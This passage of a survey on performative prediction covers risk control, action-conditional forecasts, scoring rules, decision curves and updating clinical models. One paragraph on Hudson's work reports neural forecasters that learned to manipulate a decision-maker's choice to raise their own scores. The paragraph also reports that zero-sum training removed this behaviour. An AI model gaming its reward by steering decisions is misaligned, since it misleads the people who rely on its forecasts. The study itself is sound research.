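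They tested the procedure on the same public credit data as Perdomo and colleagues, with a different simulated reaction. Applicants who could get under the cut-off by lowering their score by 0.3 did so. The loss was the share of all applicants whom the bank approved automatically and who then became seriously delinquent. The target was α = 0.3, with Δα = 0.082, 2,000 cases per step and a permitted failure rate of 10%. This target was lenient, because about 43% of the applicants in the sample were future delinquents and the bank could approve more than two thirds of those delinquents and still meet it.

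Li and colleagues calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The failure rate was close to zero at τ = 2 and even at τ = 1, which is below that bound. As τ decreased further, the rate first exceeded 10% somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. As with retraining, the theoretical condition was stricter than necessary in this simulation. Larger values of τ led to more, smaller steps.

A second experiment, with 10,000 cases per step, controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses on data in which only 6.4% of applicants became delinquent. Focusing on the worst tenth multiplies the required τ by ten for a given sensitivity. Li and colleagues report that each run ended within the target range, which was wide, from 0.13 to 0.25.

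A bank using this procedure would have to choose τ from its knowledge of the applicants, since it can't observe the sensitivity in advance. If it guesses too low, it loses the guarantee. If it guesses very high, or collects too few cases, the procedure may never move from its starting point. The bank also needs outcomes for a representative sample of applicants at each step, but at the start it approves nobody automatically, so it learns about defaults only from the loans its human reviewers grant.

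## Proofs for predictions made separately for each action

If a decision changes the outcome, the obvious remedy is to predict the outcome separately for each possible decision, as already suggested for loans and social distancing. These action-conditional predictions lead to good decisions if they are accurate, but making them accurate requires knowing what happens after actions that the institution may never have taken.

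### What small errors cost

Let p̂(x, a) be the forecast of p*(x, a), the true probability of the event for a person with features x after action a. Suppose that all losses lie between 0 and 1 and that no forecast is off by more than e. Using p̂ instead of p* then changes the expected loss of an action by at most e, because ℓ(a, 0) and ℓ(a, 1) differ by at most 1. Let â be the action with the lowest forecast loss and a′ any other action. Then

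true loss of â ≤ forecast loss of â + e ≤ forecast loss of a′ + e ≤ true loss of a′ + 2e.

So choosing the action that looks best adds at most 2e to the loss per person. This is a bound on policy regret, because the loss of a′ includes the outcomes that a′ would have led to. The chain resembles the one for roughly calibrated forecasts, but it needs forecasts that are nearly right for every person and every action, which is a much stronger requirement than matching the frequencies in large groups.

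The factor of two is again necessary. If two actions have true risks of a bad outcome of 0.5 + e and 0.5 − e, and both forecasts are 0.5, the decision-maker may choose the worse action, which raises the expected loss by 2e. In the clinic example, when treatment adds 0.1 to the loss, treating a patient in group B lowers the expected loss by 0.2, and treating one in group A raises it by 0.05. Forecasts with errors below 0.1 therefore guarantee the right choice for B, but the same guarantee for A requires errors below 0.025.

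### Learning the forecasts from records

Nobody observes p*(x, a) directly. A record contains a person's features, the action taken and the one outcome that followed. The frequency of the event among people with features x who received action a equals p*(x, a) under two assumptions.

- There are no unmeasured common causes: nothing outside x influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.
- There is overlap: every action had some chance of being the one taken for every kind of case.

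An unmeasured common cause of treatment and outcome can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the hospital doesn't record frailty. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% for frail patients and from 20% to 10% for the others. Doctors can see who is frail, and they treat 80% of frail patients and 20% of the rest. In the records, 42% of treated patients die and 28% of untreated ones do, so a treatment that lowers everyone's risk by 10 points appears to raise it by 14. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

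A well-known pneumonia model illustrates the problem with overlap. As Zezulka and Genin (2025) recount in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, the model gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent asthmatics home because of this prediction would have put them in danger. If every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, we can't learn from the records how asthmatics would do at home.

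### When a fixed rule leaves nothing to compare

A threshold rule violates overlap because everyone with the same features gets the same action. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study this problem by treating the prediction as the action. A person's outcome is y = g(x, ŷ) plus noise, where x is the person's features and ŷ is the prediction the person received. They aim to learn g from records of x, ŷ and y so that they can predict outcomes under a new model.

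They prove that this is impossible in general if ŷ is a fixed function of x. Suppose that y = x + 0.5ŷ and the bank's model predicts ŷ = 2x. Every record then satisfies y = 2x, so the formulas y = 2x, y = ŷ and y = x + 0.5ŷ all fit perfectly. If the bank switches to a model that predicts 0 for everyone, the three formulas give 2x, 0 and x. Only the last is right, but the bank could not have identified it from the old records alone.

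Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are more informative. In the simplest, the old model added random noise to its predictions, so the records can be used to evaluate any new model whose predictions had some chance of occurring under the old one. To produce such records, a lender would have to set interest rates partly at random, which the researchers consider unrealistic under current regulation.

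Alternatively, the deployed model may be more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If the bank had used ŷ = 2x + x² in the example, the outcomes would follow y = 2x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of x is known to be linear, the squared term must come from the prediction, and its size gives the prediction's coefficient, 0.5.

Predictions that take only a few values can also help identify the effect of the prediction on outcomes. People just above and just below a cut-off between two values are almost identical but receive different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off measures that effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

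However, the results for complicated models and for discrete predictions both assume that the effects of features and predictions simply add up. For a yes-or-no treatment, this means that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If its cost is also the same for everyone, the best policy is to treat everybody or nobody. The clinic's treatment violates the assumption because it prevented 5 bad outcomes in one group and 30 in the other. When the assumption fails, the jump at a cut-off measures the effect only for people near the cut-off.

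Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on census data with simulated reactions to predictions. When the old predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, including them as an input made forecasts under a new model less accurate than leaving them out. A little noise in the old predictions reversed this. The simulations show that ordinary learning methods can find the effect of predictions when the records contain the necessary information, but the researchers built the required conditions into the data.

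An institution also has to record the predictions people received. Suppose it ignores them and predicts y from x alone, and y moves by α for each unit change in the prediction. Switching models then adds to its squared error α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions.

### Why calibration for each action is too weak

Acting on forecasts that are calibrated for each action can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the forecasts. Institutions might settle for such forecasts because few can forecast every person's risk to within a small error. The following example has two equally common types of people.

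| Type | Risk under action 0 | Forecast for action 0 | Risk under action 1 | Forecast for action 1 | Action with the lower forecast | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| II | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

The forecasts for action 0 are exact. Those for action 1 are calibrated, because half of all people would have a bad outcome if everyone received action 1. Yet choosing the action with the lower forecast gives an average risk of 0.6, whereas giving everyone the same action, whichever it is, results in 0.5. Choosing the best action for each type would give 0.4.

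The forecast of 0.5 is right for the whole population, but the decision rule applies action 1 only to type II, where the risk is 0.8. Kim and Perdomo point out that calibration has to hold for each combination of forecasts across actions. In the example, people with the combination 0.4 and 0.5 are all of type I, and their risk under action 1 is 0.2. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions. Ten forecast values and five actions give 100,000 combinations, most of which would contain too few people to check.

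A version of decision calibration needs far fewer groups because it averages only over the people who receive each action. The example does not satisfy this version, because those who receive action 1 have a forecast of 0.5 but a risk of 0.8.

### One predictor for many goals

Kim and Perdomo use this idea to build predictors that serve several decision-makers at once. They distinguish forecasting from steering. A forecaster might want to minimise (a − y)², where the action a is the announced number. A school district that wants pupils to graduate has the loss 1 − y, which depends only on the outcome. Somebody else might want to steer the same outcome in the opposite direction. In the theory of retraining, one chooses the loss before training, so a new goal requires a new model.

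A performative omnipredictor is a single set of action-conditional predictions that works for every loss on a list. For each loss, the user chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss for each person. The resulting rule must do at least as well as every rule in a comparison set H, up to a permitted error, when each rule is judged on the outcomes it would produce.

The true probabilities p*(x, a) have this property, but they may be too complicated to learn, and a simple approximation can be useless. In one of Kim and Perdomo's examples, x and a are each 1 or −1, and the probability of the event is 0.5 + βxa. With β = 0.3, the probability is 80% when the action matches the person (a = x) and 20% when it doesn't. A logistic regression with separate terms for x and a forecasts 50% for everyone, even with unlimited data from a randomised trial, because neither x nor a alone predicts the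 outcome.

Their solution is to require accuracy only where the decisions depend on it. For a given loss, let R(h) be the real average loss from using rule h, and R̂(h) the average loss that the predictor forecasts for it. Let b be the rule that follows the predictor. For every loss on the list, the predictor must satisfy

- |R̂(b) − R(b)| ≤ ε for its own rule b, and
- |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε for every rival rule h in H.

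The guarantee then follows in one line:

R(b) ≤ R̂(b) + ε ≤ R̂(h) + ε ≤ R(h) + 2ε.

This has the same structure as the 2e bound, but the errors can now cancel across people. The proof also uses only half of each condition, namely that the predictor must not greatly underestimate the risk of its own rule or greatly overestimate the risk of a rival. In the two-type example, it forecasts an average risk of 0.45 for its own rule when the real risk is 0.6, so it fails the condition on its own rule by a wide margin.

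Kim and Perdomo also give an algorithm for finding such a predictor.

1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for every person and every action.
2. Search for a loss and a rule for which the forecast loss and the real loss differ by at least ε.
3. If there is one, shift the forecasts for the actions that this rule takes, and search again. Otherwise stop.

With losses between 0 and 1, each shift reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over the actions, by at least ε². With K actions, this distance starts at no more than K, so the algorithm stops after at most K/ε² shifts. For two actions and ε = 0.05, that is at most 800 shifts. The complexity of the final predictor depends on the losses and rules, but not on how complicated p* is.

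The search requires the real loss of rules that nobody has used. A trial that assigns the K actions at random can supply it, since

R(h) = K × E[ℓ(x, a, y) × 1{h(x) = a}].

We can estimate the loss of a rule h by keeping the cases where the random action matches the one h would have taken, and multiplying their losses by K to make up for the rest. The same trial can evaluate many rules. For two actions, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, Kim and Perdomo's bound requires about 12,000 cases for one rule and one loss, and about 63,000 for a million rules and ten losses. The full algorithm needs more because its rule changes after each shift and it checks the new rule on fresh data. The number of cases it needs grows like K³/ε⁴, which is about 1.3 million in this example before constants and logarithms. The search can also be computationally hard in the worst case, although practical methods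 often work.

Unlike the theorems about retraining, these results don't require people to react gradually or the loss to be convex. But they apply only to outcome performativity, which excludes strategic behaviour and effects between people. The mix of people may change for outside reasons, for example when a new housing estate changes a school's intake, but the designer has to list the possible changes in advance, and a pupil with given features must still respond to help in the same way.

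### Options that nobody tries

Kim and Perdomo assume a randomised trial, but most institutions see outcomes only for the actions they choose. Suppose the decision-maker in the two-type example notices that 80% of type II have a bad outcome under action 1, and corrects that forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. Action 0 then has the lower forecast for both types, so everyone receives it. The forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 for action 0 match the observed rates exactly, so someone auditing only the chosen actions finds no error.

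People of type I would still be better off with action 1, since their real risk under it is 0.2 and not the forecast 0.5. None of them receives action 1, so no outcome contradicts the forecast. The decision-maker loses 0.2 for each person of type I, or 0.1 per person on average. The policy regret over T people is therefore 0.1 × T, which grows linearly even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for every action taken. The predictor now meets Kim and Perdomo's condition on its own rule but violates the one on rival rules. It forecasts an average risk of 0.55 for the rule that gives each type its better action, but the real average is 0.4.

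The opposite mistake, a forecast that is too optimistic, corrects itself. If the forecast for type I under action 1 had been 0.1, the decision-maker would have tried action 1 and found a risk of 0.2. A forecast that is too pessimistic can last forever, because the decision-maker avoids the action and never sees the outcomes that would refute the forecast. This is why many bandit algorithms pick the action with the lowest plausible loss.

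A simple way to avoid the trap is to explore first. Take T cases of one kind and a few possible actions. The decision-maker assigns actions at random in the first N cases and then uses the one with the best record. Since losses are at most 1, the exploration costs at most N. The estimated frequencies have errors of order 1/√N, so by the 2e bound each later case costs an amount of that order, which adds up to about T/√N. The total is of order

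N + T/√N.

More exploration increases the first term and reduces the second. At N = T^(2/3), both are of order T^(2/3). If the decision-maker has to learn about m kinds of case separately, the errors are of order √(m/N), and the best choice of N gives a total of order m^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

For a million cases, with all constants set to 1, this is about 25,000 for two kinds of case and 93,000 for a hundred. Never trying action 1 in the two-type example gives a regret of 100,000, so exploring is worthwhile there, but the advantage can disappear when there are many small groups to learn about. Algorithms that move cases towards the better action as evidence comes in can reduce the regret to order √T, again for a fixed number of groups. All of these algorithms still have to give some people an action that looks worse at the time.

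### Paying for conditional forecasts

A decision-maker may also buy the forecasts from an expert, who could be a person or an AI system. In a decision market, for example, traders bet on what would happen after each action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best predicted outcome and cancels the bets on the other actions. An expert's score depends on which action the decision-maker takes, so the expert has a reason to influence the choice.

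Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of intensive-care patients whose risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Suppose the hospital pays by the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what actually happened. An honest expert leads the hospital to provide care, and the expected score is

0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50.

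If the expert instead claims that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital withholds that care. The forecast that 90% die without it is then correct, and the expected score rises to −0.33, because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% risk. The false forecast about extra care doesn't lower the score, since the hospital never sees what that care would have done.

Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If one expert supplies the forecasts and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can guarantee the right choice. The accuracy-only penalty of Boeken and colleagues would remove the gain from lying, but the expert would still have no reason to be honest about the care the hospital withholds.

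Randomised decisions provide such a reason. Hudson reports that Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 how to get honest forecasts if every action has a positive probability. To see why this can work, let π(a) be the probability of action a and s_a the expected score of the forecast for a. If the hospital divides the score by π(a) whenever it takes action a, the expected payment is

Σ_a π(a) × s_a / π(a) = Σ_a s_a.

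The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing the probabilities and loses by misreporting any forecast. Multiplying by K in Kim and Perdomo's trial serves the same purpose. In the example, an honest expert expects −0.83 and the liar expects −2.73, no matter how rarely the hospital withholds care.

But the hospital has to withhold the treatment sometimes. Doing so with a probability of 1% would leave 10 of every 1,000 patients untreated and cause about seven additional deaths. The hospital would also have to multiply the scores for those ten by 100, which would make the payments erratic. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

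Hudson's alternative is to make two or more experts compete. Each expert receives their own score minus the average score of the others:

payment to i = s_i − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} s_j.

For each action, the hospital uses the most favourable forecast from any expert, and then takes the action that looks best. If an expert makes the outcome more predictable, the rivals' scores now rise too, so the expert gains nothing by doing it.

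Suppose one expert claims that 95% would die with extra care, while the other truthfully says 20%. The hospital uses the 20% and provides care. The liar's expected payment is −1.91 and the honest expert's is +1.91. If both lie, the hospital withholds care and both receive zero, but either could expect to earn 1.91 by switching to the truth. Exaggerating the benefits of a bad action doesn't work either. If both experts claim that only 5% would die without care, one of them can report the true 90% without changing the decision, and earn more by being more accurate.

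Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the decision-maker takes the best action, and that among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Experts may still be wrong about actions the decision-maker doesn't take. Some randomisation fixes this, and it can be limited to actions the decision-maker finds acceptable, so the hospital would never have to withhold life-saving care.

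The proof assumes that all experts know the true probabilities. This is a demanding assumption, because competition rewards experts for honesty but doesn't give them knowledge they lack. If both experts wrongly believe that action 1 is bad for type I, they will honestly say so, and nobody will discover the mistake.

Hudson also tested zero-sum training on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Under ordinary training, a network could improve its score by influencing the decision. It became more accurate about the chosen actions but much less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training improved both accuracy and results, and it removed manipulative behaviour that a network had already learned. In one version, the two competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly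 switched off, so they differed. This is weak evidence that the method tolerates small disagreements, but it doesn't test experts with substantially different information. The environment was also far simpler than any hospital.

### Is performativity only a question about potential outcomes?

Zezulka and Genin argue that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem, which they trace to forecasting what will actually happen instead of the potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to a person under each available action. An ordinary forecast averages the potential outcomes according to how often each action was taken in the past. When an employment office labels someone "high risk", this could mean that the person will stay unemployed unless the office helps, or whatever the office does, so one caseworker may treat the person as urgent and another as hopeless.

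They reject two other responses to performativity. A forecaster who aims only to be correct might give asthmatics a middling risk, so that confused doctors provide middling care and the forecast comes true. A forecaster who aims to steer might understate the risks of some job seekers to get them into training, but caseworkers who notice will stop trusting the forecasts. Separate forecasts for each action avoid both problems, and people with different goals can use them. In an analysis of Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin estimated that training the job seekers at highest risk would narrow the gap between men and women without increasing long-term unemployment overall. Officials who prioritized the worst off and officials who prioritized efficiency could both have supported that policy.

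This diagnosis fits the clinic and the pneumonia model well. In both cases, the harm comes from applying a forecast made under one policy to another, and separate forecasts for each action would prevent that. The Swiss estimates still depend on the assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes, and Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that untried interventions are difficult to handle with statistical methods.

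Kim and Perdomo are less convincing when they describe performative omnipredictors as estimates of each individual's potential outcomes. In the two-type example, take a predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone under both actions, and let the comparison set contain only the two policies that treat everyone alike. For someone who wants to minimise bad outcomes, this predictor meets both of Kim and Perdomo's conditions exactly, but all its individual forecasts are wrong, so it would not help a caseworker decide about one person. An omnipredictor supports comparisons among the policies in its comparison set, and whether it supports more depends on how rich that set is.

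The diagnosis also assumes that reporting the forecasts doesn't change the potential outcomes. Zezulka and Genin note that it could, because doctors may become complacent about a patient who is predicted to do well with treatment, and a patient who overhears a bad forecast may respond less well. They expect such effects to be small if the people who make the decision keep the forecasts to themselves and don't also provide the treatment. In a school, however, the teacher who sees a pupil's forecast often also provides the help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite research on the Pygmalion effect, in which high expectations improve performance.

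A public forecast of a bank run may involve no separate action, because depositors react to the announcement itself. One can treat each possible announcement as an action and estimate the chance of a run after each, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues do for individual predictions. But a newspaper can't solve the problem by publishing all the estimates, because a report that a run has a 10% chance after one announcement and a 90% chance after another is itself a new announcement that depositors will react to.

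## Formal models and simulations of treatment thresholds

Most medical risk models make one prediction per patient rather than one for each possible treatment, and doctors compare that prediction with a cut-off. They may give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, or reserve scarce ventilators for patients who are predicted to do well. Researchers have worked out in detail what these rules assume about the effect of treatment and what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

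### The treatment threshold

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out the medical version of a decision threshold based on benefits and harms. If treatment brings a benefit B to patients who have a disease and a harm H to those who don't, doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above H / (H + B). If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%.

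A diagnostic test creates two thresholds. Suppose a harmless test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. Treating only patients who test positive is better than treating nobody when the probability of disease is above 0.2H / (0.2H + 0.9B), and better than treating everybody when it is below 0.8H / (0.8H + 0.1B). If B = 9H, testing is the best option when the probability of disease is between 2.4% and 47%.

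This reasoning suits diagnosis, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't when the doctor decides. Predicting a heart attack in the next ten years is different, because the treatment is meant to prevent the event the model predicts.

### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the threshold into a way of evaluating prediction models, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It uses a quantity called net benefit, which Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains for clinicians. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least t. Of n patients, TP are above the cut-off and have the event, and FP are above it and don't. The net benefit is

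NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. At a cut-off of t = 10%, the harm of nine unnecessary treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of cut-offs, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

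If s is the share of patients above the cut-off and q is the frequency of the event among them, the formula becomes

NB(t) = s × (q − t)/(1 − t).

The model beats treating no one exactly when q is above t, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the event's frequency among patients below the cut-off is less than t. The earlier proof about swap regret implies that calibrated forecasts can't do worse than either policy on average. Hoessly credits this result to Van Calster and colleagues (2016).

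The guarantee covers the whole population but not each group within it. In one of Hoessly's examples, 50 people have a forecast of 80% and 50 have a forecast of 20%, and both forecasts are calibrated. But ten of those with the high forecast are men whose real risk is 40%, and ten of those with the low forecast are women whose real risk is 60%. At a cut-off of 50%, using the model is better overall than treating everyone or treating no one. Among men alone, however, treating no one would be better than using the model, and among women alone, treating everyone would be better.

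When treatment can prevent the event, net benefit measures the real gain only under further assumptions. Suppose that the records describe untreated patients and that treatment would prevent the same fraction r of events in every group. If an event costs L and treatment costs k, treating the patients above the cut-off gains

rL × TP/n − k × (TP + FP)/n = (rL − k) × NB(t), where t = k/(rL).

If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and taking it is 2% as bad as having a heart attack, the right cut-off for treatment is a risk of 0.02/0.25, or 8%. Net benefit at that cut-off is proportional to the real gain, so it ranks models correctly.

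The ranking can be wrong if r varies. In the two-group clinic from the first section, treatment prevents 6% of bad outcomes in group A and 75% in group B. At a cut-off of 0.5, the net benefit is 0.30 for treating A and −0.10 for treating B, even though treating B prevents six times as many bad outcomes.

### A harmful model with a rising AUC

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) study the effect of deploying a prediction model. Their set-up has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, which divides patients into two groups. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off.

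"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes than under the earlier policy.

The medical example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients unnecessary side effects, so it treats only those with a good chance of living another six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The following numbers are invented for illustration and use a cut-off of 60%.

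| Tumour growth | Patients | Alive at six months when all were treated | Forecast | Treated under the new rule | Alive at six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 70 | 70% | Yes | 70 |
| Fast | 100 | 50 | 50% | No | 30 |

The new rule leads to 20 more deaths, all among the patients who lost a treatment that helped them. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

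A rising AUC can also be a good sign. Because doctors used to treat everyone or no one, only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC rises, either the group with the higher forecast now has the outcome more often, or the group with the lower forecast has it less often. If we know the earlier policy, we know which group changed, and therefore whether the change was good.

| Predicted outcome | Whom doctors treat after deployment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
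|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good | Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad | Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad | Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers the common case of a new preventive treatment for high-risk patients. If the treatment works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was helping patients. The model's AUC before deployment does not appear in the table, so even excellent results on past records don't show that the new policy will help patients.

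Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the change in AUC for many combinations of treatment effects and patient groups. They included only treatments that were beneficial on average, since regulators rarely approve others. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared, including some whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such models could arise even when the treatment's effect did not differ strongly between groups. The calculations used no patient data, so they don't show how common these models are in hospitals.

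The table depends heavily on the assumption that the earlier policy was constant. Doctors usually treat some patients differently already. If a new model then changes the treatment of both groups, the direction in which the AUC moves no longer shows who gained or lost. The table also compares the new policy only with the earlier one, so treating group A in the two-group clinic would count as an improvement because it is better than treating no one.

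### Calibrated before and after deployment

A calibration check would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since only 30% of patients with a 50% forecast survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the same holds generally in their set-up. If a model is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat only one of the groups, it stays calibrated after deployment only if no group's outcomes have changed.

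1. The threshold rule treats the two groups differently, so their forecasts must differ. Each forecast therefore belongs to exactly one group.
2. Calibration on the historical data means that each group's forecast equals its outcome rate under the earlier policy.
3. Calibration after deployment means that the same forecast equals the group's outcome rate under the new policy. The two rates must therefore be equal.
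4. If a group's treatment changed, one of these rates is its rate with treatment and the other is its rate without. Since they are equal, the treatment has no effect on that group's outcome rate.

Step 1 fails when there are more features, because different kinds of patient can then get the same forecast. Suppose two equally common kinds both have a risk of 60%, and treatment lowers the risk to 40% for one and raises it to 80% for the other. If doctors start treating both, the forecast of 60% stays calibrated although everyone's risk has changed. The total number of events still can't change if the mix of patients stays the same, because it must match the total of the forecasts both before and after deployment.

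Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong because they count only the predicted outcome. If radiotherapy had no effect on survival in patients with fast-growing tumours, withholding it would have spared 100 patients its side effects, as the hospital intended, and left calibration unchanged.

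As in the two-group clinic, a loss of calibration isn't enough to tell whether a model did good or harm. The miscalibration can also disappear when the model is updated. If the hospital refits its model to the new records, the survival forecast for patients with fast-growing tumours becomes 30%. Doctors following the cut-off still withhold radiotherapy from these patients, 30% of them still survive, and the model is now perfectly calibrated. An auditor who sees only the records from after the first deployment will find nothing wrong.

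### Why the two results about calibration don't conflict

The radiotherapy model was calibrated before deployment, so it should do no harm on average according to the result Hoessly explains, but it is harmful under van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition. Both conclusions are correct because they rest on different ways of evaluating the decision.

To calculate the net benefit, take survival as the predicted event. The cut-off of 60% implies that treating someone who dies within six months does 1.5 times as much harm as treating a survivor does good. On the historical records, the model's rule has a net benefit of

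70/200 − 1.5 × 30/200 = 0.125.

Treating everyone has a net benefit of 120/200 − 1.5 × 80/200 = 0, the same as treating no one. The model therefore appears better than both policies. But this calculation assumes that the 50 survivors with fast-growing tumours would have lived without radiotherapy. It also assumes that treatment benefits every survivor equally, whereas in the example it saves only patients with fast-growing tumours.

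Repeating the calculation after deployment makes the model look even better. Its net benefit is still 0.125, but the net benefit of treating everyone falls to 100/200 − 1.5 × 100/200 = −0.25. The new records contain only 100 survivors because the hospital withheld radiotherapy from patients who needed it. If the hospital went back to treating everyone, 120 would survive.

Net benefit is related to swap regret, which holds outcomes fixed. The definition of harm, like policy regret, compares the outcomes that the two policies lead to. A decision curve can be a good guide for a diagnostic model, but for a model that predicts an outcome treatment might change, it needs to be accompanied by evidence about the treatment's effect on patients above and below the cut-off.

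### A rational doctor misled by a good forecast

A doctor may also use a prediction to learn how well a treatment works. *2-Step Agent* simulates a doctor who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing the prediction, then chooses the treatment that looks best.

In the simulation, patients weigh 80 kg on average. Survival in months is 12, minus a tenth of the patient's weight in kilograms, plus the dose of chemotherapy, plus some noise. The dose follows a protocol based on weight and averages 12 units, so the average patient lives 16 months. A regression model trained on 1,000 of these patients predicts survival from weight alone. For a new patient, the doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units. The higher dose adds ten months of survival compared with the lower one, and the doctor picks it if it seems likely to add more than five.

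The simulations varied one of the doctor's initial beliefs at a time, with 50 runs for each value and 24,400 runs in the main experiments. When only the belief about the treatment's effect was wrong, the prediction largely corrected it and led to better decisions. But when the doctor was wrong about past doses, the prediction could lead to worse outcomes than having no prediction.

A simplified calculation shows why. The doctor knows that an 80 kg patient would live four months without chemotherapy, so a forecast of 16 months means past doses added 12. If the doctor is certain that past patients received 30 units on average, each unit seems to add only 0.4 months. The higher dose seems to add four months compared with the lower one, so the doctor chooses the lower dose, and the patient loses ten months of expected survival. Without the forecast, the doctor would have kept the correct belief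 that each unit adds a month.

On this calculation, the doctor makes the wrong choice only if they believe that past doses averaged more than 24 units, twice the true figure. The simulated harm therefore requires a large mistake, though a smaller one could cause harm with a different treatment cut-off. A mistake about patients' average survival, apart from the effects of weight and treatment, changed decisions only if it was extreme. However, when the prediction model was too simple for the data, even a moderate mistake about patients' weights could lead to harm. Increasing the number of patient features from 2 to 32 made almost no difference.

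Real doctors don't calculate like this, and *2-Step Agent* doesn't test them. But its simulation shows that better reasoning isn't a sufficient safeguard, since the simulated doctor makes no errors of logic. It also suggests an easy precaution: telling a model's users what treatment the patients in its training data received.

### Updating a score that doctors act on

Hospitals replace their models as patients and treatments change, and each new model is trained on data from patients whose doctors acted on the old one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with influenza. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination. A model refitted to the vaccinated population then predicts a low risk, which could suggest that vaccination is no longer necessary.

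In their formal model, ρ_e is a patient's score after e updates. Doctors act on the previous score, and the new score equals the risk that results from their actions, so ρ_e = h(ρ_{e−1}) for some function h. A higher score leads to more intervention, and intervention lowers the risk, so h is decreasing. Exactly one score is unchanged by an update. If the slope of h at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle there unless they start there, and end up alternating between two values. If interventions respond weakly enough to scores, and risks to interventions, the scores converge, much as in the theorem on retraining.

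One of their numerical examples divides a patient's risk factors into a fixed part s, such as age, and a part a that doctors can change. Doctors intervene when the score is above 50% and withdraw resources when it is below. With their formulas, the log-odds of the new score are

s + a + (1/2 − ρ_{e−1}) × (a + √(1 + a²)).

Two patients with the same initial risk can then have very different histories.

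| Patient | First score | Scores after successive updates |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1, a = 0 | 73% | 68%, 69%, 69%, 69%, … |
| s = −3, a = 4 | 73% | 29%, 94%, 7%, 99%, 5%, 99%, … |

Doctors have little influence on the first patient's risk, and the score soon settles. The second patient's risk depends mostly on factors doctors can change. When the score is 99%, doctors provide intensive care, which lowers the risk to 5%. When the score is updated to 5%, they withdraw that care and the risk returns to 99%. Each score exactly matches the risk in the period that supplied its data but is off by 94 percentage points in the next period.

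Liley and colleagues use a counterexample to show that even scores that converge may not lead to the fewest bad outcomes possible with the available resources. They also prove that a model fitted by a better method can have worse measured performance, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

They suggest keeping a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. This group's outcomes show the risk without score-based interventions, but its members lose any benefit from the score. Another option is to record the interventions and model their effects, which requires more frequent observations. A third is to apply each new score on top of the old ones instead of replacing them. The part of the preprint on this strategy was not peer reviewed, and the scores became chaotic in some of its simulations.

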